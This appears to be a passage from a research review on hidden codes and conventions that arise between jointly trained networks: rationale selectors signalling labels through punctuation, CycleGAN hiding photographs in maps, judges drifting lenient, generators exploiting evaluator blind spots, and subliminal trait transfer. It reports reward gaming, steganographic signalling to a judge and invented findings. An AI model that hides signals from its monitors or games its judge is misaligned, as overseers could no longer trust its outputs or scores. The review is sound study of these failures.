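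The code is as arbitrary as those in Lewis's signalling game, since swapping the comma and the full stop would work equally well. Unlike a trigger, it carries information about the label. The comma helps the predictor because it appears with one label and not the other, whereas a generator can benefit from using a trigger, such as a stock phrase, in every answer.

The incentives also differ. True labels discourage a convention between a generator and a judge, as in the marker model, but they reinforce the code in rationalisation because both networks are rewarded when the predictor is right.

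### Colour words in beer reviews

Yu and colleagues looked for such a code in reviews of beers' appearance. They trained the original two-network design and penalised selections that took more than 20% of the words or were split into more than three pieces. The selector tended to choose colour words. One review called a beer cloudy, "pretty gross" and like swamp water, and the selector took "yellow", two instances of "no" and the opening words "really cloudy lots". Most of these reviews begin by describing the colour, so a selector can divide the colour words between the two labels and use them as signals.

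The pair's accuracy on held-out reviews was 76.4%, against 82.3% for a predictor that received the full text. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to a code that fitted the training reviews but not new ones. The evidence is indirect, because a beer's colour may be real evidence of whether a reviewer liked its look, and a predictor limited to a few words will usually lose some accuracy. But the word limit probably explains only a small part of the loss, because a version with one of the remedies below reached 80.4% with selections of similar length.

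Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence. They first trained a classifier on the full text, then passed its predicted label to the selector. On a balanced set of reviews, the selector and its partner reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for the full text. A separate predictor trained on the words the selector had left out reached 85.8%, compared with 83.1% when the selection was random. The selector had therefore removed less of the evidence than random selection would have, yet its partner was almost as accurate as a model given the whole review.

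### Remedies and why they work or fail

#### A predictor for the unselected words

Yu and colleagues turned that last measurement into a training signal. Their third network, the complement predictor, predicts the label from the words the selector leaves out. Training penalizes the selector unless the complement predictor does worse than the main predictor by a set margin. If the selector picks only a comma, the complement predictor can still use phrases such as "pretty gross", and the penalty applies. The selector has to pick the informative words to avoid the penalty.

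For the selector that received a predicted label, the remedy cut accuracy on the leftover words from 85.8% to 73.6%, while the main predictor lost less than two points. For the original design, the change was small, from 74.6% to 73.2%. Both final figures are still far above the roughly 50% that a complete rationale would leave. Yu and colleagues prove that a sufficient, short and complete selection is the best solution to their objective, but not that training will find it. A review may also contain more evidence than the word limit allows the selector to take.

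#### A class-wise adversary

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) removes the incentive to develop a code by adding an imitator. For the negative class, one selector picks evidence from negative reviews. A second picks words from positive reviews and tries to make them look like the first selector's choices. A discriminator tries to tell the two selections apart, and the first selector is rewarded for helping it.

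Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of all reviews contain a comma, while "gross" appears in 8% of negative reviews and 1% of positive ones. If the first selector always picks a comma, the imitator can do the same, and the discriminator can only guess. But if it picks "gross" wherever the word occurs, the imitator can match it in only 1% of its own reviews. Training therefore favours only words that are more common in one class.

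The proof treats a review as a bag of words that occur independently, which isn't true of real reviews. The selector's choices are usually scored by F1, which combines the share of selected words that human annotators had also marked with the share of marked words that the selector found. On beer reviews, the adversary raised F1 from 56.2 to 59.9 for appearance and from 47.5 to 50.9 for palate, but lowered it from 57.3 to 40.1 for aroma.

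#### Unequal learning rates

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FR*, attribute degeneration to the predictor learning faster than the selector. The predictor fits the near-random selections of early training before the selector has found anything better, and the selector then follows the predictor's mistakes. In experiments that varied the two learning rates, the rationales were usually better with a slower predictor, and best when its rate was about a fifth of the selector's.

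In the marker model, by contrast, a faster judge limited the marker more, but that marker was unrelated to correctness. A selector can link the comma to the label, and true labels then push the predictor towards the comma. A fast learner on the receiving side can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the sender can make the pattern informative. Slowing the predictor also affects only the start of the process, and the right ratio takes careful tuning.

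#### A shared encoder

To avoid that tuning, Liu, Wang and colleagues gave both networks the same encoder, the part that turns words into internal representations, and left each with only a small output layer of its own. The two networks then learn at the same speed. The selector also runs the full text through the encoder, which makes the encoder less likely to specialise in a few punctuation marks. F1 rose from 72.3 to 82.8 for appearance, from 58.1 to 73.4 for aroma and from 65.5 to 67.0 for palate. Their proof that a predictor with a shared encoder gives the same output for every uninformative rationale assumes that both networks have fitted the data perfectly.

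They also taught the selector a code to see whether joint training would remove it. Before training the two networks together on palate reviews, they trained the selector to include a review's first word for one label and leave it out for the other. They stopped this initial training at four different levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy of the planted code at the start | Separate encoders: accuracy | Separate encoders: F1 | Shared encoder: accuracy | Shared encoder: F1 |
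|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62–63% | 87.2% | 43.9 | 84.0% | 59.6 |
| 66–67% | 83.9% | 42.7 | 81.5% | 63.4 |
| 71% | 84.1% | 10.8 | 88.3% | 58.1 |
| about 75.5% | 87.6% | 8.8 | 84.8% | 51.0 |

With separate encoders, the match with human annotators fell almost to zero once the planted code was right 71% of the time, but the pair's accuracy did not fall, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. A shared encoder gave much better protection, though its F1 was still below the 67.0 it reached without the planted code.

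This success does not mean that a language model should judge its own answers. The networks in *FR* share an encoder, but outside labels determine whether the predictor is right. Without such labels, a model that scores its own answers can gradually become lenient, as in *Soft-SVeRL*.

### Correlations that the selector creates in clean data

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show why the two models can develop a code even when the training data are clean, for example when negative reviews contain no more commas than positive ones. They call a pattern *T* trivial if it is independent of the label *Y* in the original data, so that P(Y|T) = P(Y). But the predictor trains only on what the selector *g* has picked, where the relevant probability is P(Y|T,g), which can be quite different.

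Suppose there are 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and each contains at least one full stop, so the presence of a full stop in a review doesn't predict its label. If the selector picks a full stop in 60% of the positive reviews and 40% of the negative ones, 300 of the 500 rationales that contain one come from positive reviews. A full stop in the rationale then predicts a positive label with 60% accuracy. The predictor learns this, and its feedback rewards the selector for widening the difference.

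To show how easily a predictor picks up such patterns, Liu, Niu and colleagues trained a selector only to take about 10% of each text, not to help the predictor. A predictor trained on these random fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on its training reviews. A predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests they contained little real evidence.

This result is weaker than it looks. The selector had no incentive to encode anything, and the predictor did poorly on new reviews, so it had probably memorised fragments instead of learning a code. The 58% may also understate the evidence in the fragments, because a predictor trained on whole reviews has not learned to handle fragments. The experiment does show that a predictor will fit noise if it is given noise, which is the step that starts the cycle.

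Their remedy adds an attacker, a network that picks words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review and get the review labelled positive. Training pushes the predictor to give both labels equal probability when it receives the attacker's selection, so the full stop no longer signals a positive label.

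The attacker succeeded often against the original design but only about half the time against predictors trained with the remedy. Some of its early successes may have come from real evidence, since a favourable review can contain a complaint. With about 10% of the words selected, the remedy raised F1 for appearance from 48.8 to 57.8 when added to the original design and from 50.8 to 57.7 when added to the shared encoder. Liu, Niu and colleagues used one random seed for all their text experiments, so the size of these gains is uncertain. They also cite Zheng and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that some of the earlier remedies cannot guarantee an end to degeneration.

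Replacing the small recurrent network in the shared-encoder design with BERT, a stronger, pretrained language model, did not solve the problem either. F1 for appearance fell from 50.8 to 26.4 with similar amounts of text selected, and the researchers' remedy raised it only to 33.6. A more powerful network may communicate more easily through trivial patterns, but BERT may also be harder to train in this arrangement, and F1 cannot distinguish between these explanations.

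### Explainers that encode the answer in their choice of features

The same failure occurs with images, where it is easier to measure. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that explain a classification by selecting the most important pixels. One of them, L2X, trains a selector and a predictor together. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it reached 96.0% accuracy while showing the predictor a single pixel from each image.

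A selector that has already recognised a handwritten digit can convey it to the predictor through the position of a single pixel, even though the pixel itself reveals very little about the digit. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the choice of one pixel can convey up to log₂ 784, or about 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only about 3.3 bits. The code needs ten positions, one per digit, and the predictor can ignore whether the pixel is black or white.

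Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective rewards such a code. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty grows with the number of features selected, then the best solution selects at most one feature per example. Selecting nothing can also be a signal, as in another jointly trained pair in their experiments, which identified some digits by showing few pixels or none.

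To expose the code, they trained a separate evaluator on images in which each pixel was kept or hidden at random. Because the selection was independent of the digit, the evaluator could learn what pixel values reveal but not a code based on position. Given L2X's selections, it was right 11.4% of the time, about chance for ten digits, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with the selector. This drop is the clearest measurement of a code that works only for the partner it developed with. However, the evaluator had no selector of its own, so the result does not show that a second pair would settle on different pixels.

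The evaluator had to be trained independently of the selector. An established alternative is to train a fresh predictor on the selector's output, but Jethani and colleagues point out that this predictor would learn the code too. Similarly, a new judge trained on the old generator's answers may learn the convention it was supposed to detect.

The remedy trains the predictor on random selections from the start, while the selector still learns from the predictor's accuracy. Because the predictor never trains on the selector's choices, it cannot learn a code from them. Accuracy on MNIST was 93.8% with the pair's own predictor and 86.7% with the independent evaluator. On chest X-rays, where about half the patients had an enlarged heart, L2X scored 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% with the evaluator. Two radiologists ranked the explanations from four methods on 50 of these X-rays. The remedy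 had the best average rank, 1.08, and L2X had the worst, 3.57.

An explanation that looks reasonable can also contain a code. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. If a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, imaging of the heart is the useful evidence. If the test is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector that reads the blood test can show the predictor only the relevant scan. The predictor then infers the test result from the type of scan, and the explanation omits the test that determined which scan was selected. In simulated data with this structure, jointly trained pairs selected the deciding feature in 24% to 62% of cases, compared with 100% with the remedy.

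A comparable case with a generator and a judge would be an essay whose choice of examples is sensible but also signals something to the judge. Researchers could not simply delete that choice to see whether the score falls, as they could with a meaningless closing phrase.

### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN, a system that translates images from one style to another, developed a code without labels. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017). One network, *F*, turns a photograph *x* into a map, and another, *G*, turns the map back into a photograph. Two other networks check whether the results look like real maps and photographs. Training also penalises the difference between the original photograph and the one recovered from the map, ‖G(F(x)) − x‖.

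An ordinary map doesn't hold enough information to satisfy this penalty. Many photographs correspond to the same map, since a map doesn't record the colour of roofs or the position of every tree. Yet the recovered photographs were nearly identical to the originals. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the roof was plain grey on the map.

The map stored the missing details as variations in brightness too faint for people to see. When Chu and colleagues added random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, the recovered photograph changed almost as much as it did under much stronger noise. JPEG compression also destroyed the reconstruction, while smooth changes to the map had little effect. They then edited a tree into a photograph in two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. Adding both changes to the original map made both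 trees appear in the recovered photograph. Adding one of them to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree, so the signal depended partly on the image around it.

The receiving network adapted as well. Chu and colleagues searched for the smallest alteration to a map that would make *G* produce a photograph of their choice, and found that it became smaller as training went on. They interpret this as *G* cooperating by becoming more sensitive to hidden signals. A judge would show the same development if it rewarded a phrase more and more as its generator wrote it more often. However, the researchers measured this with alterations they had computed themselves, not ones that *F* produced, so *G* may have become more sensitive to faint detail in general.

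*F* and *G* are both trained to recover the photograph, and the hidden signal helps because it contains details otherwise unavailable to *G*. A trigger doesn't have to describe the input or vary from one answer to the next, so a test that measures how much information a pattern carries could find CycleGAN's code but miss a phrase that appears in every answer.

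## Which judge objectives let a convention grow

In CycleGAN, the hidden signal helped both networks, so training both of them strengthened it. A useless pattern may help or hurt a judge of written answers, depending on what the judge is trained on. Some current systems train the judge on verdicts about correctness, and others train it to tell real answers from generated ones. A third group has no outside standard in the reward and relies on agreement among several outputs or between a model and a copy of itself.

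### Judges trained on correctness

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, train one language model both to write programs and to compare them. For each programming problem the model writes four programs, which earn 1 if they pass every test and 0 otherwise. The same model then reads the programs in pairs and gives each a score from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to a number *v* between 0 and 1. If *y* is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, the judge's reward for a pair is

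$$r = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\big(|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\big)\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big)$$

so a score earns something only if it lies within 0.2 of the truth.

A convention usually grows because the generator is rewarded for programs the judge scores highly. Here the tests set the generator's reward, so the judge's score doesn't affect it. The two roles still affect each other because they share weights and train on the same programs. Singh and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong.

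Without the 0.2 limit, the judge learns to give every program a middling score. Such a score is never the best choice on average, but it loses little reward when the judge is unsure. If a program is 60% likely to be correct, a score of 1 earns 0.6 on average and a score of 0.5 earns 0.5. With the limit, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, so the advantage of scoring 1 grows from 0.1 to 0.6.

The other failure is that the generator may drift towards writing empty programs. If both programs in a pair are wrong, the judge can earn the full reward by scoring both near 0, which is very easy when the programs are empty. Once the generator has drifted, its own reward does little to correct it, because four failed programs all earn 0 and give no direction for improvement, while the judge's objective keeps updating the shared weights. The remedy is to train the judge only on pairs with at least one correct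 program, so that it earns no reward when the generator writes no correct programs.

Neither failure is a shared convention, although Singh and colleagues write that generator and verifier "collude" in such cases. A judge that gives everything 0.5 rewards no particular pattern, and a judge that scores an empty program near 0 is scoring it correctly.

With both rules in place, training on the two tasks improved the programs themselves. Each method was given eight outputs per problem, so the baseline wrote eight programs while the co-trained model wrote four programs and four comparisons. The co-trained model still solved 2.9 and 2.7 percentage points more of the problems on two versions of LiveCodeBench, and 8.7 points more on CodeContests. A variant of the method trained the judge on programs collected in advance from the starting model. This variant did worse on all three benchmarks when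 each model had to pick the best of its own programs, which suggests that a judge benefits from training on what its generator currently writes.

*Cooper* also uses correct labels, but it gets its wrong answers from a different writer. At each step Math-Verify, a program that compares an answer with a reference, picks one of the generator's answers that it considers correct. An assistant language model rewrites this answer so that the reasoning ends in a wrong result, and Math-Verify confirms that the result is wrong. The judge then trains on the pair with the loss

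$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(o_{\text{pos}}) - R(o_{\text{neg}})\big)$$

where *R* is the judge's score, *o*_pos the original answer and *o*_neg the rewritten one. Math-Verify suits this job because it seldom approves a wrong answer. On one benchmark, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were correct, although it missed another 204 correct answers.

The source of the wrong answers matters if the generator has started to write a useless phrase such as "Checked step by step". If the assistant model keeps the phrase when it rewrites an answer, the phrase adds the same bonus to the scores of the original and the rewrite. The bonus cancels in the difference, so the update does nothing to remove it. If the assistant model drops the phrase, it appears only in correct answers during the judge's training, and each update makes the bonus larger. The generator's own wrong answers with the phrase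 would correct this, but the judge never trains on them.

Correct labels can therefore strengthen a useless pattern if the right and wrong examples come from different writers. This follows from the loss function, but nobody has reported it happening. In the run described earlier, updating the judge prevented the collapse that occurred with a static judge. Using the generator's own failures as wrong examples would mean that both kinds of example came from the same writer, but Math-Verify rejects so many correct answers that some of them would be labelled wrong.

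### Judges trained to tell real answers from generated ones

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforced adversarial learning, a method that needs only a collection of good answers, called references, and uses no verdicts on correctness during training. The judge reads a prompt and an answer and estimates the probability that the answer came from the references rather than the generator. The generator's reward is that probability, or zero if the answer is badly formatted. The generator reasons before it answers, but the judge never receives the reasoning.

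Under this objective, a useless pattern becomes a disadvantage as soon as the generator overuses it. For any feature *f*, the best possible estimate from that feature alone, with equal numbers of real and generated answers, is

$$D^*(f) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(f)}{p_{\text{ref}}(f) + p_{\text{gen}}(f)}$$

where *p*_ref and *p*_gen are the shares of real and generated answers that have the feature. Suppose "Checked step by step" ends 2% of the references and 50% of the generator's answers. An answer with the phrase then has about a 4% chance of being real, and an answer without it about 66%. The generator earns more by leaving the phrase out, and the pressure disappears only when it uses the phrase as often as the references do.

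A judge trained on true labels would only stop rewarding the phrase, and the generator would keep the habit. A judge trained to recognise generated text removes the habit, but it also leads the generator to copy any useless habits in the reference texts.

#### Features that fool the judge for a while

The judge can penalise a new pattern only after training on examples of it. Bou and colleagues observed this delay when they trained a generator to take the title of a project funded by the US National Institutes of Health and write a grant abstract that could pass for the real one. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and then recovered. Bou and colleagues interpret this as a cycle in which a new feature fools the judge until the judge adapts, and then brings little reward even though the generator still uses it.

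A judge that trained only on the latest abstracts might forget an old trick, and the generator could then use it again. To prevent this, the researchers mixed randomly chosen abstracts from earlier in training into the judge's data. The judge's accuracy on these old abstracts stayed high throughout.

They also kept two copies of the judge. One was trained on the data. The other gave the rewards, and after each update its weights moved a small fraction τ of the way towards the first copy's. This prevents sudden changes in the reward, but it also delays corrections. If τ were 0.01, the reward copy would need about 69 updates to close half the gap, and a trick that fooled the judge would keep working in the meantime. Another rule skips the judge's updates when the judge has become too accurate, because a generator that never fools the judge learns little from it.

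These short-lived bonuses look more like flaws in the judge than conventions. The judge rewarded the new feature because it had not yet learned to penalise it, not because its own training data had taught it to. To confirm this, an experimenter would have to identify the features and check whether the judge had the same weakness before training began.

#### Whether the tricks work on outsiders

Bou and colleagues also tested evaluators who had taken no part in training. Each evaluator saw a title with one real and one generated abstract and had to pick the generated one. The table gives the share of wrong choices, which would be 50% for guessing. All the human evaluators held or were studying for a doctorate in a biomedical field. The last column gives the average for five language models.

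| Writer of the abstract | Human experts fooled | Language models fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Generator after training | 55% | 35% |
| Generator before training | 44% | at most 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

Much of what the generator learned therefore also works on outsiders, including models from three other developers. A code private to the generator and its judge would not have this effect. The generator may also have private habits that don't transfer, which the test does not measure. The human result has a margin of error of nine points, so the experts may have been guessing.

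An abstract can also look real without being good. The generator knew only the title of each project, so it invented the preliminary findings in its abstracts. The judge's objective does not penalise an invented finding that resembles a real one.

#### Comparison with a frozen judge and with exact rewards

In another experiment, the generator had to write research abstracts without being told that the real abstracts used as references were all biomedical. One version used a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which received a real abstract for comparison and was told that the real ones were biomedical. The generator's reward rose steadily, but at the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a co-trained judge, almost all the abstracts became biomedical and their variety returned to roughly its starting level.

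The two judges also differed in model and scoring method, so training may not explain the whole difference. But the objective explains the result well. A frozen judge that gives a high score to an abstract about oysters will score the hundredth one just as highly, while a judge trained on the generator's output would soon learn that such an abstract is almost certainly generated.

Tasks with exact answers give a stricter test, because correctness is easy to measure even if the generator never trains on it. On four-digit multiplication, a generator trained with a four-billion-parameter co-trained judge reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for one trained on exact rewards. Judge size mattered in an arithmetic puzzle solved in code, where the generator scored 87.8% with a 32-billion-parameter judge and 71.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, compared with 85.8% with exact rewards.

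These results show that the judge's reward can track correctness without labels for the generator's answers. However, the references were all correct, so they carried nearly the same information as an answer key. A number or a short formula also leaves little room for a stock phrase.

### Judges that audit a copy of themselves

In *RECURSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) study a model that learns to evaluate other models' answers. It reads an answer and a list of criteria, reasons about each criterion and writes YES or NO. A copy of the same model, called the checker and refreshed after every update, then scores this evaluation, and that score is the only reward. The learner therefore acts as the generator, even though it writes evaluations, and the checker acts as the judge.

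In one version, the checker also answered YES or NO, to whether the learner had judged each criterion correctly, and the reward was the share of YES answers. In the other, the checker gave the whole evaluation a single score from 0 to 4. The table shows the changes between training steps 10 and 100, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Checker's format | Learner's YES rate | Reward | Learner's accuracy |
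|---|---|---|---|
| YES or NO for each criterion | 73.0% → 79.1% | 0.465 → 0.698 | 72.9% → 73.0% |
| One score from 0 to 4 | 70.7% → 69.5% | 0.484 → 0.656 | 72.4% → 78.7% |

With the shared format the reward rose by half and accuracy did not move. Liu and colleagues trace this to the shared weights. An update that makes YES more likely in the learner's evaluations also makes it more likely in the checker's replies, because the same network produces both in the same format. They write the reward as

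$$S = aU + bB + \varepsilon$$

where *U* is the quality of the reasoning, *B* is a general tendency to write YES, and ε is noise. The shared format makes *b* positive, so the reward can rise through *B* alone. When the checker writes a number instead, a habit of writing YES no longer raises the reward directly. The paper does not claim that *b* falls to zero or that a numerical score closes every shortcut.

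The habit of writing YES may not be the whole explanation. The checker's share of YES answers rose by about 23 points, nearly four times as much as the learner's. The learner may also have started writing evaluations that sounded more convincing. Giving the evaluations from step 100 to the checker from step 10 would help separate these causes. The early checker has not yet become lenient, so a high score from it would suggest that the writing played a part. The accuracy figures need care because the paper elsewhere reports only 60.8% for the untrained model on the same questions. The difference between the two formats is more reliable than the accuracy levels themselves.

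Whichever cause dominates, a preference for YES is hardly arbitrary. The reward formula counts YES answers, so every pair trained this way has the same incentive to drift towards them. A checker from a separate run would probably be lenient too, so the leniency is a weakness of the design rather than a convention of one pair.

#### How long self-auditing keeps working

The numerical score delayed the problem but did not remove it. The main run, with a model of nine billion parameters, worked best at about step 130. By step 200, accuracy on the hardest criteria had risen further, from 73.7% to 75.9%, so a developer who followed only those criteria would have kept training. But accuracy on the full list of criteria for the same prompts had fallen from 95.3% to 89.7%, and the correlation between the model's verdicts and human ratings of summaries had fallen from 0.441 to 0.345, below the untrained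 model's 0.422.

Liu and colleagues use 100 prompts with human-checked labels to decide when to stop training. They measure the learner's accuracy and the checker's error, and give the checker's error twice the weight because training compares pairs of scores, each of which may be wrong. These labels never enter the reward, but the developer needs them to know which checkpoint to keep.

The researchers argue that the checker should improve together with the learner. A frozen copy of the untrained model produced a weaker learner, which reached at most 62.7% on the hard criteria. But a larger outside checker, also frozen and with 27 billion parameters, brought the learner to 73.1%, almost as high as the self-audited model. It was also steadier, and its learner's correlation with human ratings of summaries ended at 0.459. The self-audited model did better on medical questions, scoring 85.9%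 against 79.8% at their best checkpoints. Much of the frozen copy's disadvantage may therefore come from its limited ability rather than from being frozen.

Removing the audit altogether gave the worst result on the hard criteria. When the reward depended only on matching the majority of the learner's own evaluations, accuracy reached 65.3% and then fell to 56.5%, below its starting level.

### Rewards for agreement

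In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) reward the judge for agreement among the reports it scores. Their system, SCORE, uses one model to write research reports and to evaluate them. As evaluator, the model chooses which qualities to assess and how much each should count, then scores eight reports on the same question. The scores train the writer. The choice of criteria earns a separate reward, which is higher when the eight reports' conclusions are more alike. Similarity is measured with TF-IDF, which compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to unusual ones.

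This measure increases whether the reports agree on a fact or only on a phrase. Suppose a criterion such as "balanced tone" leads every report to end with the same cautious sentence. The conclusions become more alike, so the evaluator gets more reward for choosing that criterion. Reports that meet the criterion score higher, so the writer produces the sentence more often. Both updates reinforce the sentence, and another run could settle on a different criterion and a different sentence. Of the objectives discussed here, this one most directly encourages a shared convention.

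Zhu and colleagues saw part of this process when they stopped training the writer but kept training the evaluator. The share of valid citations in the reports dropped sharply. They explain that the evaluator had learned to choose superficial criteria that made the reports more uniform. Citing outside sources makes reports differ from one another, so the evaluator benefited from avoiding criteria that encouraged citation.

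Here, unlike in experiments with frozen judges, it was the evaluator that changed, adopting criteria that made the writer's text more predictable. The evidence for a convention is still indirect. A drop in citations shows that the criteria got worse, but not that the evaluator came to favour a particular phrase or that an evaluator from another run would have chosen differently.

In the full system, an outside model, GPT-5.2, adjusts the range of permitted criteria every five steps, and a report earns nothing if the evaluator has not searched for enough evidence about it. Despite these safeguards, training collapsed when the model wrote ten reports per question instead of eight, and it collapsed earlier with more training questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the additional data, which would normally make a model more robust, gave the writer more opportunities to find and exploit the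 evaluator's blind spots.

When training stayed stable, the clearest gains were in citations. In one research agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of valid citations rose from 36% to 66%, whereas training with DPO lowered it to 31%. Overall quality rose from 32.0 to 35.9, but DPO reached almost the same score. GPT-5.2 shaped the criteria used in training and also graded the final reports, so some of the improvement may reflect its grading tendencies.

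#### Checks that the solver writes for itself

*Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses both agreement and a small number of labels. One model solves science questions and writes checks in plain language, such as working backwards from the answer to the data in the question. A fixed outside model applies every check to every solution and records a pass or a fail.

In the first stage, the questions have known answers. A check gets a positive reward if it passes every correct solution, and the reward grows with the share of wrong solutions it rejects. If it fails any correct solution, the reward is negative. The second stage has no known answers. A solution's reward is the share of checks it passes. When rewarding the checks, the system treats solutions that pass at least 80% of them as correct.

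According to the paper, a simple reward for agreement would favour trivial checks. A check of the format alone passes nearly every solution, so agreement is high. But if every check passes every solution, all the solutions earn the same reward and the solver cannot learn which were right.

A useless pattern could also develop while the checks still separate the solutions. Suppose the model writes 16 solutions and 16 checks. Half of the solutions state their units at the end, and 14 of the checks test only for that. The eight solutions with units pass at least 14 checks, or 87.5%, so they count as correct. The other eight pass at most two. The 14 checks on units earn the full reward because they accept the first eight solutions and reject the rest. A check that finds a real error in one of the first eight earns a negative reward if it also rejects any of the others.

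Like the judge in the marker model that gained from spreading its scores, the checks earn more by dividing the solutions sharply. The feature that divides them need not be related to correctness. If most checks had started by looking for a different feature, that feature would have become the standard.

*Sci-CoE* adds two rewards that work against this. A fixed language model turns the meaning of each check into a list of numbers. Checks earn more for staying close to the average meaning, which discourages nonsense, and for differing from one another in direction, which discourages repetition. The paper justifies variety with a formula for the variance of the average verdict of *M* checks:

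$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{M}\,\big[1 + (M-1)\rho\big]$$

Here ε is the error rate of each check and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each check is wrong 20% of the time, the variance of a single check is 0.16. Averaging sixteen checks reduces this to 0.01 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.085 if the correlation is 0.5. The reward for variety measures differences in meaning rather than in errors, so it can reward two checks on different topics even if they miss the same mistake.

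Another advantage of the checks is that people can read them. If 14 of 16 checks were about units, a developer could see that, whereas a judge that returns only a number doesn't show what it rewards.

The labels were essential. When He and colleagues skipped the first stage and trained only on agreement, the model did worse than before training on several benchmarks. The first stage brought an overall improvement with as few as 400 labelled questions. With both stages, Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 61.6% to 65.7%. That is eight more correct answers out of 198, so the smaller gain on the much larger MMLU-Pro benchmark, from 63.2% to 64.3%, is more reliable evidence.

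### What the reported gains leave open

The runs that rewarded YES answers or agreement support Wang and colleagues' warning about shared blind spots. The warning fits less well where tests or correct references limited what the judge could reward, because co-training in those cases did as well as exact rewards or improved the answers.

A gain in accuracy does not rule out a convention, however. A generator can learn to solve more problems and also to end each solution with a phrase that only its own judge scores higher. The phrase would not affect accuracy, so the average would still rise. The collapses do not establish a convention either, because most pairs with the same objective would probably show the same leniency and trivial checks.

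The evaluation of grant abstracts is the closest of these experiments to a direct test for a convention, because it used outside judges. But it measured whether whole abstracts looked real, not which features earned a bonus.

Bou and colleagues already have most of what they need for a better test. On each exact-answer task, they trained judges of several sizes, each with its own copy of the same starting generator. They could score every generator's answers with the judges from the other runs without training anything new. A larger judge might disagree with a smaller one simply because it is more capable, so the cleanest test would use judges of the same size that differ only in their random seeds.

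## Patterns that pass only between models of the same origin

Judges that differ only in their random seeds still start from the same weights, and in many systems the generator does too. Those weights contain many accidental associations between unrelated things. If the word "cat" in a prompt makes a model slightly more likely to write a 7 than a 3, a copy of that model has the same tendency. A generator and a judge can therefore share these associations before they train together.

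### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they named subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment, they told a teacher model in a prompt that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. After a student model trained on these numbers, which never mention cats, it sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.

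The usual explanation is that the teacher and student share weights. The prompt about cats changes the teacher's numbers through particular connections in the network. A student with the same connections can imitate the numbers by strengthening those connections, which also gives it the liking for cats. Experiments in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) support this by isolating a single direction in the teacher's internal activity that corresponded to the trait. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect, and adding it to a model without the prompt was enough to produce the effect. Shuffling the numbers also destroys the signal, which *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) takes as a sign that the numbers carry no meaning another kind of model could use.

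Researchers disagree about whether the two models must share an origin. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student built on the same Qwen model as its teacher became better at counting letters by training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures. Results in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) may reconcile these findings. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers and a Llama student in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. A shared origin therefore seems to make transfer much stronger but not to be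 necessary.

In these experiments the student learns either from text that the teacher wrote or from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each token. A judge passes on much less information, since it only picks which of the student's own answers is better. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a trait could still pass from judge to student. Both were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judge's weights stayed fixed. The student wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. Adding a statement of love for an animal, such as lions, to the judge's prompt changed the probability it gave each list. The judge preferred the list whose probability rose most and rejected the one whose probability rose least. One student trained on these pairs with DPO, and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The first gave the judge's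 animal a higher probability than the second did on 96% of test questions for lions and 82% for cats, but on only 52% for pandas, which is about chance.

A second round of DPO reduced the effect for all three animals. The result also depended on access to the judge's internal probabilities. When the same prompted judge instead gave its choice between two lists in words, as most language-model judges do, the students moved in the wrong direction for all three animals.

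### A judge's favourite animal

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* tests a setup closer to the loop in which a generator trains on a judge's scores. Keuntae Kim and Yong Suk Choi used two small models as students, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. Each student wrote lists of either invented words or numbers such as 3.47. The judge was the student's own starting model, given a favourite animal either by a sentence in its prompt ("You love elephants...") or by fine-tuning. A list's score was the log-probability the judge gave it, except that lists containing an animal's name received the lowest score in their group. GRPO trained the student on these scores for 80 steps.

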